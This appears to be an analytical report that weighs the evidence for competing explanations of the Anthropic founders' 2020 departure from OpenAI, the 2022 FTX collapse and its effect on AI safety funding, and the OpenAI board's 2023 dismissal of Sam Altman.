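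All of these statements date from years after the split, when both siblings were running a competitor. But Amodei's distrust began well before Anthropic existed. In late 2017, as Musk was withdrawing, OpenAI's leaders discussed a fundraising idea that insiders called the "Countries" plan. Five people told Roose that Brockman and Sutskever had considered auctioning rights to OpenAI's future AGI to governments. The two reasoned that governments would eventually take such a powerful technology away from a private company, so OpenAI might as well sell the rights first and use the money to build it.

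Hagey and Jin trace the idea to a presentation by a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired. The adviser proposed that OpenAI help AI companies and governments coordinate, and Brockman saw a way to raise money. When Amodei asked which governments would buy, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei considered this close to treason and thought about quitting. In December 2017 he warned Brockman, Sutskever and other executives by email that the plan would intensify an arms race and damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

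Amodei's email shows that he doubted the judgment of OpenAI's leaders three years before he left, whichever description of the plan is right. In it, however, he mainly criticized Brockman and Sutskever. His complaints about Altman are mostly about promises. After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei said he would stay if Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge, and Altman agreed. Amodei later learned from Brockman that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job.

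Long describes a smaller incident from the private testing of GPT-3. Altman gave Amodei a list of approved customers, and Amodei says he later found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. Amodei kept notes on such episodes and wrote in them, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." The notes, which he marked as private, are good evidence of what he believed, but they give only his side of each conversation.

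Hao connects these grievances with safety. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book, she writes that Amodei took the possibility of AI devastating civilization very seriously. In her account, he therefore saw Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal, and his apparent habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, as a danger to humanity and not just a technology executive's ordinary manoeuvring. This reading shows why Amodei speaks of trust and safety together. It also makes the explanation harder to test, because someone who reasons this way can treat almost any broken promise as a safety problem.

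The 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit produced sworn testimony about Altman's honesty, but the most relevant part concerns events after the Amodeis had left. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati had stayed at OpenAI in 2020 and taken on wider responsibilities when Dario Amodei left, so she was not simply defending his faction, but like him she now runs a competing company. Her testimony makes his complaint more believable but does not confirm any of the incidents he described.

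The claim that distrust of OpenAI's leaders was a reason for Dario Amodei's departure is *supported*. His 2017 email and his notes confirm the distrust, and OpenAI's defenders dispute whether it was fair more than whether he felt it. There is much less evidence about why his colleagues left with him. The claim that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously is *partly supported*. They released GPT-3 without a content filter, but by then the safety staff had stopped opposing the launch.

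### Ambition and internal politics

Hagey and Jin found that Anthropic's founders left partly because of old fights over power and credit. Some of Altman's defenders go further and dismiss Amodei as a man who wanted Altman's job and failed to get it.

Many of the fights involved Brockman. When he asked to join the language-model project, Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him away from it. Daniela Amodei, who led the project together with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than accept him. Dario Amodei then told a staff meeting that Radford did not want to work with Brockman, which mortified Radford. Dario Amodei was also angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet former president Barack Obama without him.

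Status came up again in 2019, when Amodei asked to become vice president of research. Altman agreed, and that November he emailed the board to say that Amodei would report directly to him and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Altman wrote, Amodei had promised "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". The email shows that rank and recognition were part of the dispute more than a year before the split, although it is Altman's account of the bargain, written to the board that supervised him.

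The agreement soon broke down. A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and said he had heard this from another executive. Daniela Amodei called in the executive, who said she knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said so, according to Hagey and Jin, and the siblings began shouting at him. Altman remembers the meeting differently and says he accused them only of "political behavior".

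Amodei's side also did things that colleagues could reasonably resent. Hao reports that his team set up channels and documents that other executives could not access, and that Amodei moved computing power from Brockman's video-game project to GPT-3. In March 2020 Altman had the executives review one another in writing, and Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of creating bureaucratic procedures to get her way. She answered him point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw his review.

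Toward the end of 2020, Altman went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Someone who wanted more power might ask to bypass the chief executive, but so might someone who no longer believed what the chief executive told the board. His refusal to work with Brockman is easier to interpret because by then, in Roose's account, Amodei regarded Brockman as power-hungry and reckless, and the two had been fighting for years.

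Internal politics is *partly supported* as a reason for the departure. The conflicts were real and shaped Amodei's conditions for staying. Whether ambition was his main motive is *unresolved*, because either ambition or distrust could have led him to found a company.

### What Anthropic's later growth can show

Anthropic has since become the kind of business that its founders supposedly left OpenAI to avoid. In a June 2026 history of the rivalry, carried by Daily Sabah, Reuters describes Anthropic as a company focused on business customers that spent about three years catching up with OpenAI and took the initiative in late 2025 with its programming tool, Claude Code. In June 2026, Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing a week before OpenAI did. Reuters devotes only a few lines to 2020, reporting that many OpenAI employees saw the departure as a rebuke of Altman's approach, though the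 founders may have left for other reasons.

This growth counts against the idea that the founders thought it wrong to sell advanced AI, which Amodei's memo had already made doubtful. It reveals little else about their motives. They would have needed billions of dollars for computing whether they believed that safety research required the most advanced models, wanted to be rich, or wanted to defeat Altman. They may also have changed their minds as the money arrived.

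Decisions that put Anthropic at a disadvantage are more informative. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 and held it back. Amodei told CFR that the delay lasted about six months and had "real commercial consequences". Hao's reporting partly supports him. She found that Anthropic had no plans for an imminent release in the autumn of 2022, when a rumour that it did led OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT. The delay is evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to give up an advantage for caution two years after leaving OpenAI. It fits their account of 2020 better than an explanation based purely on ambition, although Amodei described the delay to an interviewer who had asked whether the company's mission was just marketing.

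In the same interview, Amodei called the years since the split "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. But the two companies kept influencing each other, so their later records can't show what either would have done without the other. OpenAI hurried ChatGPT because of Anthropic, and in late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, after seeing OpenAI succeed with them.

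## The collapse of FTX and its AI safety funding in 2022

In late 2021, about a year after Dario Amodei left OpenAI, Anthropic accepted $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026), mutual acquaintances had introduced Amodei and Bankman-Fried, who shared a concern about powerful AI. Bankman-Fried was also one of the best-known donors in effective altruism, and his foundation became a major funder of AI safety research in 2022, before FTX collapsed that November.

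Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, where customers could buy, sell and store cryptocurrencies, and Alameda Research, a trading firm he had founded in 2017. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other customers could trade. In return, FTX gave Alameda a large line of credit and let it run negative balances. The fullest judicial account of what followed is Parker (2026), the opinion in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* that rejected his appeal. Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by more than $40 billion in late 2021, but cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2022, and by June the surplus was down to about $10 billion. Its lenders recalled some of their loans. On November 2 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX could not pay them all. On November 11 it filed for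 bankruptcy with about $8 billion missing from customers' accounts, and Bankman-Fried lost his post.

Nobody decided FTX should collapse, so the three questions about a board's decision have to change. For FTX, the questions are why the customers' money was missing, why the shortage came to light in November 2022, and why nobody had stopped it earlier.

### The Future Fund

The FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and as much as $1 billion, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. By September it had committed about $160 million, by its own count, to work on AI, pandemic prevention and other causes.

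The fund's AI money went to research groups and individuals. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received $6.5 million from FTX's charitable arm. Ought, which was building a research assistant from language models, received $5 million, and the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make advanced AI do what people intend, received $1.25 million. The fund also announced an essay contest with prizes of up to $1.5 million for anyone who could change its staff's minds about the risks of AI.

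The fund's staff resigned on November 10, the day before the bankruptcy. Reynolds (2022) reported the next morning, in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, that their open letter had reached the public through a journalist's Twitter account. In the letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that they could no longer process grants and would probably be unable to honour many existing commitments. They had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that supplied the money. They condemned deception by FTX's leaders "to the extent that" it had occurred, and wrote that they were following the news online like everyone else.

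Both reasons the five staff signatories gave for resigning are *supported*, although they also had their own reputations to protect. The fund depended on Bankman-Fried's companies, which had stopped paying even their customers.

### A run on a solvent exchange

Bankman-Fried's own explanation is that FTX was solvent but a sudden wave of withdrawals left it temporarily short of cash. He repeated the claim on November 6, 2025, two days after his appeal hearing, in a post reproduced in White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*. He defined solvency as having "more assets than liabilities" and said that even the managers of the bankrupt companies now admitted that FTX had been solvent in this sense before, during and after the bankruptcy filing.

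White calls this definition his own, but American bankruptcy law also compares a company's debts with a fair valuation of its property. Another common test is whether the company can pay its debts when they fall due, and FTX plainly failed that test on November 11.

The comparison of assets with debts also depends heavily on how the assets are valued. Alameda held mostly cryptocurrency, including coins connected to FTX itself, and these lost value as customers fled. At his trial, Bankman-Fried defended a message that read "FTX is fine. Assets are fine" by saying that Alameda's assets then exceeded its debts by roughly $10 billion. He testified that this surplus fell within days to "only a little bit above" zero, while customers were trying to withdraw their money, and that he then deleted the message.

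A more serious difficulty with comparing FTX to a bank is that the two make different promises. A bank lends out deposits, as its depositors know, so a run can ruin even a sound bank. FTX had told its customers that it kept their assets safe and did not invest them. An exchange that kept that promise could return every deposit in full on the same day. But Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that FTX did not have enough assets to meet customers' withdrawals.

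Bankman-Fried's lawyers answered that FTX offered margin trading, in which customers borrow to make larger bets and temporarily give up the use of some assets. Parker replied that only some customers had chosen margin trading, and that none had agreed to a transfer of their money to Alameda under false pretences.

The run is *supported* as the explanation for the timing of the collapse. It is *contradicted* as an explanation for the missing money, because withdrawals can only expose a shortage of customers' assets that already exists.

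### Carelessness and missing controls

At trial Bankman-Fried offered a second explanation, compatible with the first. He said he had made "a number of small mistakes and a number of larger mistakes", and that the biggest was not having a dedicated risk management team or a chief risk officer at FTX. He testified that he was surprised to learn in October 2022 that Alameda owed FTX $8 billion.

John Ray, a specialist in failed companies who had managed the energy company Enron after its collapse, took over FTX on the day of the bankruptcy. Six days later he told the Delaware bankruptcy court in a sworn declaration that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". He could not trust the financial statements of FTX's companies and had no complete list of their bank accounts. Many of the companies had never held a board meeting. Employees requested payments in an online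 chat, and supervisors approved them with emojis.

Ray had a reason to emphasize FTX's disorder, because he was asking the court for time and money to fix it. But Bankman-Fried, who has been his opponent ever since, also complained that FTX had no risk team.

The same declaration makes carelessness hard to accept as the whole explanation, because poor record-keeping does not account for code written to exempt a single customer from FTX's rules. Ray listed among FTX's unacceptable practices the use of software to conceal the misuse of customers' money, and a secret exemption for Alameda from the rule under which FTX automatically sold off the positions of customers whose losses grew too large. Wang later told the jury that he and Bankman-Fried had written "special privileges" into FTX's code that let Alameda withdraw unlimited amounts, backed by a credit line of $65 billion.

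Other witnesses contradicted Bankman-Fried's claim of surprise. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, described him as "unsurprised" to learn that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from FTX. Can Sun, the general counsel, testified that Bankman-Fried had asked him to come up with legal justifications for the missing funds and was "not surprised at all" to hear that the facts supported none of them.

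Careless bookkeeping is *partly supported* as an explanation. FTX's records were chaotic, but the chaos does not account for the transfers to Alameda. The absence of controls is *supported* as the reason nobody stopped the misuse sooner, but it does not explain why Bankman-Fried took the money. It is also not fully independent of the fraud, since he controlled both companies and could have appointed a risk officer at any time.

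### Deliberate fraud

The evidence of fraud came mostly from Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that he had told her to repay Alameda's lenders with FTX customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. Singh said that Bankman-Fried had told him to falsify and backdate FTX's revenue figures. Singh also said that he had signed blank checks that helped hide the source of political donations.

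Ellison, Wang and Singh had all agreed to cooperate with prosecutors and could hope for lighter punishment if their evidence proved useful, which gave them a strong motive to blame Bankman-Fried. However, some of the evidence dated from before these agreements. Christian Drappi, a software engineer at Alameda, described a meeting during the collapse that someone had secretly recorded. Ellison told her staff there that Alameda had used customers' deposits to repay its loans, and when an employee asked who had decided this, she answered that Sam had.

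After a four-week trial, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion. Kaplan found that customers lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, and that Bankman-Fried had lied on the witness stand.

In his appeal, Bankman-Fried argued mainly that the jury had heard only part of the story, because Kaplan had barred evidence of what FTX's investments were worth by the time of the trial and had not let the defence argue that he meant to repay everyone. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected the appeal on June 12, 2026. Parker relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision under which getting someone's money by lying about something important is fraud, even if the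 liar doesn't intend the victim to end up poorer. Under that rule, Bankman-Fried had defrauded FTX's customers as soon as their money went to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return" it.

Appeals judges must read trial evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, so their opinion does not weigh each witness neutrally. The case is also limited as evidence about FTX's finances, because under the rule in *Kousisis* the value of the assets had no bearing on guilt, and the jury did not have to decide whether FTX was solvent. Bankman-Fried's claim that no court has refuted his arithmetic is therefore more or less right, but the conviction did not depend on that arithmetic.

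Bankman-Fried has few options left. Kaplan had already refused him a new trial on April 28, 2026, and Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026) reports that he had tried to avoid the ruling by withdrawing his request. He still maintained his innocence in a prison interview with Li (2026), *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview*. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that in September he asked the Supreme Court to decide whether juries in such cases should hear about victims' losses and whether the forfeiture, which he calls a "crushing fine", is constitutional. White thinks the court is unlikely to take the case. Bankman-Fried has also applied for a presidential pardon.

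Deliberate fraud is *supported* as the explanation for the missing money. Witnesses with different stakes agree on it, including a lawyer and an engineer from outside the small group that ran the companies. The recording and the code also indicate fraud.

### A utilitarian gamble

Many commentators looked for the cause of the fraud in Bankman-Fried's utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Some utilitarians conclude that a donor should be risk-neutral, which means taking any gamble whose average outcome is better than the alternative, however likely it is to end in ruin.

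In a public interview in March 2022, before the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, with some caveats, and did not rule out playing repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 (twice 0.51), so a strictly risk-neutral player would always play another round. After ten rounds, the average outcome is about 22 percent better than not playing, but the chance that the world still exists is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about 0.12 percent.

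Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried thought this way in private too. She said he had talked of accepting a coin toss that would destroy the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. She also said he believed that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit with maximizing welfare. Judge Kaplan mentioned the coin toss at sentencing.

An appetite for risk does not by itself lead to fraud, since a trader can bet his own fortune on terrible odds without deceiving anyone. Bankman-Fried's philosophy would explain the crime only if it had removed his objection to lying, and there is little evidence of that beyond Ellison's testimony. She also told the jury that working under him had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal", which fits the theory, but an ordinary dishonest employer could have had the same effect.

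Former colleagues disagree about what explains Bankman-Fried's conduct. One, commenting on the Future Fund's resignation letter, thought that anyone who had heard him on a podcast could tell he had an enormous appetite for risk. Another thought the problem was "a flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards" and a belief that ends justify means, rather than an appetite for risk. This second colleague did not blame effective altruism and suspected that Bankman-Fried had always cared more about power than about doing good, but he told readers to give his guess hardly any weight.

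Bankman-Fried's use of the money is also hard to reconcile with a purely altruistic motive. Besides investments and political donations, Parker lists personal real estate and "a lavish lifestyle". The utilitarian explanation is *partly supported*. His readiness to gamble is well documented, but it remains unclear whether a moral theory led him to steal or gave him a way of talking about it afterwards.

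### The Anthropic shares

The $500 million investment in Anthropic has become the best argument for Bankman-Fried's claim that everyone would have got their money back. It bought 13.5 percent of the company, according to Grigera Naón. Anthropic then issued new shares to later investors, and by early 2024 FTX's holding had shrunk to about 7.8 percent, as ABI, the American Bankruptcy Institute, noted when the estate obtained permission to sell. (The estate is the collection of property that Ray's team managed on behalf of the people FTX owed.)

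The FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares in two rounds at $30 a share. In March 2024 it filed to sell most of the holding for $884 million, which works out to about 29.5 million shares. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that the largest buyer, an investment company tied to the government of Abu Dhabi, took 16 million shares for nearly $500 million. A little over two months later, the estate sold the remaining 15 million shares for $452 million, with the venture capital fund G Squared as the largest buyer, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*.

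The two rounds of Anthropic share sales raised about $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what Bankman-Fried had paid. White agrees that the shares helped substantially to repay customers, but the proceeds would have covered only about a sixth of the $8 billion gap.

Shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, Grigera Naón valued the shares that the estate had sold at about $35 billion, 26 times the sale price and more than four times the gap. She attributes the whole purchase to the trading firm Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's first employer, but the March filing shows that Jane Street spent just under $100 million in that round. Bankman-Fried complained to The New York Times that the administrators had sold too early.

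Bankman-Fried's complaint relies on knowledge that nobody had in 2024. The estate's job was to sell FTX's property to repay people who had already waited more than a year. Keeping the shares would have forced those people to hold a large bet on a single startup, much as he had done.

The later gains on the Anthropic stake do not refute the charge of misuse, because they do not change whether customers had agreed to the investment. Suppose that all $500 million came from customers' deposits. If Anthropic had failed, the customers would have lost $500 million on an investment they had never agreed to make. If Anthropic had succeeded and FTX had survived, they would have got back only their $500 million, and FTX's owners would have kept the profit, which comes to $34.5 billion at the 2026 valuation. At the sentencing, Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas,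 wins, and expects a shorter sentence because he can pay it back.

Customers also could not have withdrawn shares in a private company in November 2022. The bankruptcy court valued their claims at prices from the day FTX filed, so a customer who had owned one bitcoin had a claim worth about $16,900. Most customers received roughly 119 percent of their claims, or about $20,000 in this case. When the court approved the plan in October 2024, a bitcoin cost more than $60,000, so the payment was worth about a third of the coin the customer had deposited.

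### What effective altruists knew

After FTX collapsed, critics accused leading effective altruists of knowing about the fraud or, less seriously, of promoting Bankman-Fried despite having good reason to distrust him. The difference between these charges matters beyond FTX because a year later critics accused effective altruists of staging a coup at OpenAI.

The milder charge goes back to a dispute at Alameda in 2018. Kerry Vaughan, who said that friends had worked there in its first six months, described it in comments under Beckstead and colleagues' letter. He wrote that most of the staff were unhappy with Bankman-Fried and complained of reckless trading, weak safeguards on moving money, and no clear line between investors' money and Alameda's own. He also wrote that Bankman-Fried had agreed to share ownership with his co-founders but registered the firm in his name alone, then used this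 to force them out cheaply. Vaughan believed that this was widely known among the movement's leaders, including some people at the Future Fund, but said he was not accusing these leaders of knowing about fraud.

Several people who said they had worked at Alameda replied. One called Vaughan's summary inaccurate, particularly on the ownership dispute, and wrote that "there's no elaborate conspiracy". This person proved they had worked there by posting the words "wireless mouse", which another former employee recognized. The former employee whom Vaughan had quoted thought the ownership claim "overstated but not fundamentally inaccurate". As he understood it, senior staff had offered to buy Bankman-Fried out, but Bankman-Fried refused and instead bought them out, from a stronger position than he should have had.

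Vaughan had also suggested that former employees kept quiet because of agreements they signed when they left. Two former employees, one of whom had helped negotiate the terms, denied that their agreements had contained a promise not to criticize the firm, and Vaughan's source conceded that he had probably misremembered. This unusually quick correction removed one explanation for the silence, though people may still have kept quiet for other reasons.

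The same former employee roughly estimated that Alameda had earned between $10 million and $30 million from price differences between Japan and other markets. He said it had lost nearly all of that through bad trades and mismanagement before the group left in 2018. Those who left therefore knew that Bankman-Fried was careless with money, but they could not have known about the misuse of FTX's deposits, because FTX did not open until 2019.

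In March 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in Time that people from Alameda had repeatedly warned leaders of the effective altruism movement about Bankman-Fried years before the collapse. She named Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, and Nick Beckstead, who led the Future Fund, among those leaders. MacAskill declined to answer her detailed questions while an investigation was under way. In November 2022 he had written that he had trusted Bankman-Fried, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, Bankman-Fried had betrayed him too.

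Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed many effective altruism projects, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate what its people had known. MacAskill and Beckstead had each sat on one of its boards while also working with the Future Fund. According to Effective Ventures, the investigators found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. The charities published only a summary, so outsiders cannot judge how the investigators treated the earlier warnings about Bankman-Fried's character.

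The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into the British charity in December 2022. It eventually concluded that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's money and had met their legal duties. This finding is more trustworthy than the charities' own summary because the Commission is independent of the movement. However, the inquiry mainly examined how the trustees had looked after the charity, not what anyone had heard about Alameda in 2018.

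The charge that leading effective altruists knew about the fraud is *unresolved* only in the sense that evidence for it is missing. The trial witnesses Parker cites said a handful of executives hid the fraud from customers, lenders and most of their own staff. The charge that leaders had reason to distrust Bankman-Fried is *partly supported*, because former colleagues confirm the 2018 dispute but disagree about how bad it was. Hindsight probably makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Vaughan's source, one of Bankman-Fried's harshest critics at the time, admitted that he had liked Bankman-Fried at first and made excuses for him for a month or two.

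### Grantees and clawbacks

Some of the Future Fund's grantees had hired staff or made plans based on grants that would never arrive. Others had received their money but could not be sure of keeping it. Open Philanthropy, the other large funder of AI safety, received a rush of requests for help and paused most of its new long-term grants while it reconsidered how much it could support.

The second problem was clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's estate demands the return of money paid out before the collapse. Federal bankruptcy law lets an estate recover payments from the previous two years if the company intended to cheat the people it owed, or if it was insolvent and received nothing of reasonably equal value in return. A supplier who sold computers to FTX in good faith could show that it had provided something of value, but a charity had usually given nothing in return for its grant,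 so it could be liable even if its staff were innocent.

Bankman-Fried's claim that FTX was solvent mattered to grantees as well as customers. If FTX had owned more than it owed when it made the grants, the estate could not have used the insolvency rule to recover them and would have had to prove an intention to cheat.

The Alignment Research Center announced that it would return the $1.25 million it had received, saying the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. The Center for AI Safety had not settled the matter by October 2023, when the estate asked the bankruptcy court for permission to demand records about the center's $6.5 million. In December, Effective Ventures agreed to pay back $26.8 million, as much as its charities had received from FTX and the foundation in 2022.

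In early 2024 the estate agreed to drop a lawsuit for at least $323.5 million against the former owners of FTX's European business, as ABI reported. But a small research group could not count on similar treatment, so it could not safely spend a grant on salaries if it might have to repay the money. The claim that FTX's collapse damaged AI safety research is *supported* for groups that lost promised grants or had to return money. How much research the field lost overall is *unresolved*, because nobody knows how much of the planned $1 billion the fund would have paid out.

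## Why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and Sutskever told him on a video call. According to 中国企业家杂志 (China Entrepreneur), Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, waiting to watch a Formula 1 race, and asked how he could help. One of the six main explanations for the dismissal was that effective altruists had staged a coup, a new accusation against them a year after FTX collapsed.

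### The rival explanations

The board's own explanation, Altman's lack of candour, came the same day and without examples. Other people soon supplied their own theories.

Within days, journalists linked the dismissal to Altman's commercial plans. Kara Swisher and Alex Heath reported that opposition to his profit-driven strategy had reached a critical point at DevDay, an OpenAI conference earlier that month where he announced customizable versions of ChatGPT.

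The story that Altman's dismissal was a coup spread quickly inside the company. McCauley later testified that the directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Outsiders suggested a motive, pointing to McCauley and Toner's links with effective altruism.

One explanation that reached the press in the same week was that Altman and Toner had quarrelled over a research paper she co-published in October 2023, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to this explanation, Altman tried to push her off the board, and she and her allies retaliated by removing him.

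On November 22, the day Altman got his job back, anonymous sources described a secret project called Q* that could reportedly solve grade-school mathematics problems. Some staff saw this as a step towards much more powerful systems and had reportedly raised concerns with the board shortly before the dismissal. Musk encouraged this kind of theory by suggesting that "something scared" Sutskever (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*).

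Executives' complaints about Altman's management emerged last. The Washington Post reported in December that complaints alleging abusive behaviour had been a major factor in his dismissal. In March 2024, The New York Times reported that Murati was among those who had raised questions about his management with the board.

### The WilmerHale review

On December 8, 2023, a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who led the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but has never released a full report.

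WilmerHale, which investigated the dismissal for the successor board, found that "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board had led to it. The firm also concluded that the old board's statement of November 17 accurately described the decision and its reasons. The only specific complaint in that statement was Altman's lack of candour. WilmerHale therefore accepted that the directors had not invented the complaint to hide another motive.

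That finding concerns what the directors believed and doesn't establish whether Altman had misled them. Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* on the day of publication that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust.

WilmerHale was more critical of how the board had acted. It found that the directors had moved on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. Those findings are hard to reconcile with the board's claim that it had followed a "deliberative review process", although WilmerHale endorsed the rest of the statement. The directors had hoped to ease "internal management challenges" and had not expected to destabilize the company.

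WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" attracted the most attention. Conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one, so the finding doesn't show that WilmerHale found no lies, though some readers inferred this because they assumed a chief executive who lied to the board would have to be removed. The 2016 bylaws required no cause for dismissal, and WilmerHale agreed that the directors had acted within their discretion. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell what standard the lawyers applied.

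WilmerHale also found that the directors had not acted out of worry about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing its technology, the state of its finances, or what it had told its investors, customers and partners. That list does not include what Altman had told the directors, which was the subject of their complaint.

The new board had an interest in defending the chief executive it had kept, which is a reason to treat its investigators' criticism of the old board with some caution. Their finding that the old board had given its real reasons for dismissing him is more convincing, because that finding did not help Altman.

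### Toner's account and the books of 2025

In May 2024 Toner gave the first detailed public account by one of the directors, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases engaged in "outright lying to the board". Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The directors learned about it on Twitter, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She added that two executives had brought the board screenshots and described "psychological abuse".

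Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, later supported the first example under oath. Khaleej Times quotes her as saying that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the launch had happened "without any semblance of board communication". She had left the board before the dismissal, so she had no part in it to defend. But she works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7* calls her relationship with him close and complicated.

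Taylor and Summers replied to Toner in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for months. That may explain why Altman did not think the launch needed the board's attention, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that he did not tell the board about it.

Toner had an obvious interest in justifying a decision that led to her losing her board seat. Her account is also difficult to test because it relies on a pattern of incidents. She said that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for each one, and that the four directors concluded only after years of this that they could not believe him. Showing that one incident was harmless may not disprove the pattern. But the evidence for the pattern can't be stronger than the evidence for the incidents, and in 2024 the public knew of only a few.

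Two books published in 2025 drew attention to the executives who worked under Altman. Fortune (2025), citing Hao's work, reported that Murati and Sutskever had both questioned whether he was suited to the job. Keach Hagey, in a Wall Street Journal article adapted from her book, wrote that Sutskever had been waiting for a board that would allow Altman to be replaced.

Lawyers in Musk's lawsuit later questioned Sutskever under oath about two of Hagey's claims, a rare check on this kind of reporting. He said he had not spoken to her and did not know who had. He confirmed that he had been waiting for the board to change, but denied expecting employees to cheer the dismissal, saying he had thought they would not "feel strongly either way".

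### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever gave this testimony in a deposition on October 1, 2025, where he also explained the origin of a 52-page memo about Altman. He had discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever collected them and sent the memo to the three directors in a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

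On the first page of his memo about Altman, Sutskever accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination." Sutskever had also written a critical memo about Brockman, which Musk's side had not seen. In April 2026, The New Yorker described a dossier of about 70 pages, which may include both memos.

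The three directors received the memo before they voted, so it is the best evidence of what they had been reading, although Sutskever wrote it to persuade them. Its complaints are mainly about how Altman treated his executives. The parts that lawyers discussed at the deposition contain nothing about a dangerous breakthrough or an excessive interest in profit.

Some of the complaints were old. Sutskever wrote that Altman had set Daniela Amodei against Murati, and that he had failed to take a firm position when Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Altman should have rejected those demands outright.

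Sutskever knew of one newer complaint first-hand. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. According to reports from the time of the dismissal, Altman also reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023. Sutskever therefore had a personal grievance, which may have made him judge Altman's other conduct more harshly.

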